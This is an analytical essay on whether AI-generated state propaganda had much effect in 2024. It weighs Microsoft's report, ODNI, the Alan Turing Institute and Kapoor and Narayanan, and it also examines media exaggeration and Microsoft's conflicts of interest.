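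The rating covers the whole campaign, including everything that people did, so the jump from 2 to 5 is not strong evidence that AI propaganda had started to work. Bot Mutiny reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see the Russian operators using its models to create campaign content. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the centre's published work seemed to be original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators did use ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials, but the centre's credibility came largely from the employees' research.

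The Iranian campaign relied more on AI-written text than the Russian one, and its results were mixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that it used seven fake Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles. It also posted AI-written comments on social media, which appeared to attract little attention. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, across the two campaigns, planting stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than using fake social media accounts.

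The operators' reports also claimed successes, including a response from a member of the European Parliament. People reporting to their bosses have reason to exaggerate, so OpenAI's separate check of the campaigns' reach is better evidence than the reports. But that check covered only reach, and two and a half years after the first ratings, OpenAI had not published any measure of how many readers believed what they read.

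## How observers read the finding

When the 2024 edition came out, hardly anyone outside Microsoft seems to have examined its finding about AI and propaganda. Reporters mostly wrote about other parts of the edition or about AI attacks in general. Analysts who went into more depth wrote about either the February 2024 disclosure of the five hacking groups or AI in elections generally, and some of their work appeared before the edition did. Their work helps readers judge whether "a limited effect" was right, but none of them was reviewing Microsoft's evidence.

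### In the news

The Associated Press story on Microsoft's 2024 report, which ABC News ran as *Cyber criminals are increasingly helping Russia and China target the US*, covered governments working with criminal gangs and didn't mention AI. That was a fair choice, since AI was the last of five findings in Microsoft's launch post, after criminal partnerships, regional conflicts, the US election and fraud. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-States Team Up with Cybercriminals for Attacks* also left AI out. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Paints Grim Security Picture* (2024) was similarly gloomy, but opened with criminals, cyberwarfare and election interference.

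Trade outlets that did cover AI made it sound more alarming than Microsoft had. Neowin's *Microsoft warns of 600M daily cyberattacks with rising AI sophistication* said that criminals and states were getting "more adept" at using generative AI. TechSpot wrote that attackers were using it to make their attacks more effective. In its launch post, Microsoft used the word "experimenting", which doesn't imply success.

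CRN Asia's *Microsoft: Generative AI cyberattacks are rising* strayed furthest from what Microsoft reported. It followed most of the launch post's passage on AI, reporting that attackers were experimenting, Chinese groups preferred images, Russian groups preferred audio, and AI could also help defenders. But it left out Tom Burt's statement in the same passage that Microsoft hadn't seen this content sway audiences. It also presented the images and audio as examples of "more sophisticated cyberattacks", although Burt was describing propaganda.

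Coverage of the February disclosure had already made a similar mistake. The headline of ITPro's *Microsoft and OpenAI warn state-backed threat actors are using generative AI* added that they were doing so "en masse to wage cyber attacks". In the article's first sentence they are only "attempting to use" it, and the disclosure covered five of the 160 groups Microsoft was tracking. Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, was more careful and quoted Microsoft's description of "early-stage, incremental moves".

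Bajak was writing for the Associated Press, which left AI out of its October 2024 story. A year later, AP opened its story on the next edition with AI. Some of that change probably reflects real growth in use, but someone who read only the agency's October stories would have thought the growth was more sudden than it was.

### Faster propaganda, similar results

The reassuring view is that AI sped up old methods of propaganda without changing what they achieved. The most official statement of this view came three weeks before Microsoft's edition, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) covers foreign interference in the US election and doesn't mention Microsoft. It said generative AI was improving and accelerating parts of foreign influence operations but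 had not revolutionised them. According to Connecticut Public's *U.S. officials say Russia is embracing AI for its election influence efforts* (2024), an official called generative AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool". CNN's Lyngaas described the assessment as a counterpoint to media and industry hype.

ODNI also said that for the content to become more dangerous, foreign groups would have to get past the restrictions in AI tools without being noticed, develop sophisticated models of their own, or target and spread their material better. In CyberScoop's *Adversaries’ generative AI use isn’t fooling the masses*, an official says they were behind on all three. Naming these obstacles is more useful than reporting only a "limited effect", because readers can check later whether the obstacles remain. Open-weight models have since weakened the first two, but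 better models help less with the third.

ODNI did not measure the effect on voters, though. CyberScoop reports that officials declined to discuss scope or impact, partly because measuring them would have required monitoring speech protected by the US Constitution. They based their judgement partly on the quality of the fakes, which they said various tools could often identify, but they may not know about fakes the tools missed. The officials also exchanged information with technology companies on tactics and attribution, so ODNI's agreement with Microsoft is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

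The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, looked at elections in many more countries. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the institute had found no conclusive evidence that AI-made disinformation had meaningfully affected election results in 2024. Stockwell gave two main reasons: there was little AI-made disinformation compared with, for example, false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often agreed with them already. The second reason would still apply if deepfakes became much more convincing, because they would still be reaching voters who had already made up their minds.

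King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* reports that the institute's researchers had found AI-enabled interference in just 19 of 112 national elections, or 17%. Some of the 112 had not yet taken place, so the figure isn't the share of completed elections with AI interference. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* quotes the institute's finding of "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" of viral AI disinformation in the US campaign than in earlier ones. Microsoft's finding doesn't cover the last four months of the US campaign.

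In December 2024, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the most ambitious argument for reassurance. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they examined every case in *Wired* magazine's database of political AI content from that year's elections. They judged that 39 of the 78 involved no intent to deceive, including one in which a candidate with laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, four of which were financial scams, they estimated that similar content made without AI, using actors or ordinary editing software, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

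The 39 cases without deceptive intent are weak evidence about state propaganda, because the database mixes foreign operations with parody, chatbot errors and candidates' own advertising. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may also have missed many cases. The cost estimates apply better to state propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that misinformation depends mainly on demand, because people look for claims that fit what they already believe, and extra fakes compete for the same limited attention. In *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, Schneier agreed and added that people share misinformation as a form of social signalling.

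*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a different paper from the DC Weekly study of the same title, offers another explanation. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone rather than attack an opponent, to limit their legal and reputational risks. If so, part of the calm in 2024 came from restraint. A covert group working for a foreign government has much less to fear from a libel suit, so it may not show the same restraint.

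### Why the finding might understate the danger

The evidence so far does not rule out three objections to "a limited effect": producing content that costs less is itself an effect, persuasion is hard to detect, and one early year is weak evidence about later years.

In January 2024, a fake recording of Joe Biden told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the man who made it said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. Kapoor and Narayanan would point out that hiring an impersonator would also have been affordable, which is true for one recording. But a thousand different recordings would cost about $1,000 with AI, and $300,000 with impersonators if each recording cost $300.

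Whether that saving matters depends on what else the group has to pay for. Connecticut Public reports that US prosecutors accused the Russian broadcaster RT of funnelling nearly $10 million to American influencers. For an operation on that scale, saving $299,000 on a thousand fakes would be only about 3% of the budget, although the $10 million would have paid for some production as well as distribution, since the influencers also made videos. For a poor group that spreads its material by phone or private message, production could be most of the cost. The DC Weekly study also found that AI could raise output without making articles less persuasive. So this objection seems right about labour and money, but it doesn't show that more people changed their minds.

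The difficulty of detection extends well beyond Microsoft. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference* found no established or agreed framework for measuring the impact of foreign influence campaigns on Britain, so Stockwell's "no conclusive evidence" has the same weakness as Burt's "we have not observed". Clint Watts, the head of Microsoft's threat analysis centre, told a conference in September 2024 that audiences had been "remarkably brilliant about detecting deepfakes in crowds", according to The Washington Times (2024). The words "in crowds" matter because Microsoft's own analysts had judged fakes more convincing in private calls and messages. Stockwell expects a higher risk in local elections, where fewer fact-checkers are watching and voters may be more open to persuasion.

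AI content can also do damage without swaying anyone's vote. PolitiFact quotes the researcher Daniel Schiff, who thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties. Stockwell describes a British candidate who received online abuse after people saw a profile picture that looked edited and wrongly concluded that the candidacy was fake. But the British rumour required no deepfake, and neither example shows that a foreign government's campaign worked better than Microsoft thought.

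The objection about time is the strongest, and Stockwell's comments illustrate it. In November 2024, National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns* quoted Stockwell saying people "should be reassured" but "there can be no complacency". A year later, in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, Stockwell (2025) wrote that the tools had evolved rapidly and that more sophisticated disinformation was making debunking harder. In Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026), Stockwell warned that the country was "not currently equipped" for AI disinformation during emergencies. Stockwell was clearly more worried by then, but these statements don't measure a trend because the subject had moved from elections to crises.

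Edward Amoroso, a former security chief at AT&T, had made a similar point about hacking when commenting on the February disclosure. Bajak reports his view that language models might not pose an obvious immediate threat but would eventually be among the most powerful weapons of every state's military. Hacking has moved in that direction with the AI-run break-ins of 2025 and 2026. But Microsoft wrote in 2026 that most malicious use of AI still centred on producing text, code or media.

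Kapoor and Narayanan reply that people have predicted a wave of AI disinformation before: when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, when Meta released LLaMA in 2023, and when AI photo editing reached ordinary phones in 2024. The wave didn't come. That is a reason for some scepticism, but three failed predictions can't support much confidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened in $n$ attempts, gives

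$$\frac{1}{n+2} = \frac{1}{5}$$

for the next one. The rule also treats every attempt as alike, whereas each new generation of models is more capable than the last, so 20% may be too low.

### Doubts about the source

Another complaint concerned how Microsoft got its evidence. Six days after the February disclosure, the well-known security writer Schneier argued in *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools* (2024) that the companies could have found the hackers only by spying on chatbot sessions. He objected to the surveillance but did not dispute the findings. If anything, reading the prompts would make the findings better grounded.

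Some readers of Schneier's blog objected. One compared the monitoring to an email provider's spam filter, and another pointed out that investigators might have identified the hackers first and looked at their chatbot use afterwards. The second suggestion is close to Microsoft's description, in which analysts began with infrastructure they had already linked to the groups. The disclosure therefore doesn't prove that anybody was reading everyone's conversations. But the profiles describe individual requests, such as one for an email to lure feminists to a website, so a person or program must have examined the text.

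In June 2024 Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan answered the critics in Schneier on Security's *Online Privacy and Overfishing*. They compared privacy to fish stocks. Each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so none noticed how far stocks had fallen overall. Likewise, they argued, people who say that cloud companies obviously monitor their users are judging by a standard that has already slipped. This is a good argument against accepting monitoring merely because it is common, but it doesn't settle whether catching state hackers is a good enough reason for it. OpenAI thought it was, and argued in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* that disclosing such cases strengthens everyone's defences.

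Microsoft also has money at stake, since it sells AI security products and promises defenders an "asymmetric advantage" from AI. It doesn't release the data behind its finding, so outsiders can't count the cases themselves. Other vendors have also used the report to make the case for AI in security. Abnormal AI's *Microsoft’s 2024 Digital Defense Report* argues that rules-based security is no longer enough and that generative AI "fills this gap".

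Microsoft sells protection against cyberattacks and gains little in that business by reporting that an AI threat had a limited effect, which makes the finding somewhat more credible. But Microsoft had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and news that misuse had achieved little was good for that business. Bajak quotes the security researcher Gary McGraw, who asked in February why companies were "selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". A company in both businesses does best if AI misuse has done little harm so far but is about to get worse, because customers then have a reason to buy protection and governments have less reason to restrict the models. Microsoft's finding and forecasts together come close to describing that situation. They could still both be correct, but the finding goes against Microsoft's interests less clearly than its security business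 alone would suggest.

The other reply is that only AI companies can see how state-backed groups use their models. This is largely true of the five hacking groups, because no outside researcher could have read their prompts, but much less true of propaganda, which has to reach the public to work. The Turing Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reached similar conclusions without Microsoft's private data, so the influence finding has outside support that the hacking disclosure lacks.

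Even the companies see only part of this activity. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that state-backed groups were spreading their work across several models, which left investigators with "just a glimpse" of it, in the words of OpenAI's Ben Nimmo. Independent researchers could check the companies' claims if they had log samples from several providers, but then more people would be reading users' conversations, which is what Schneier objected to.
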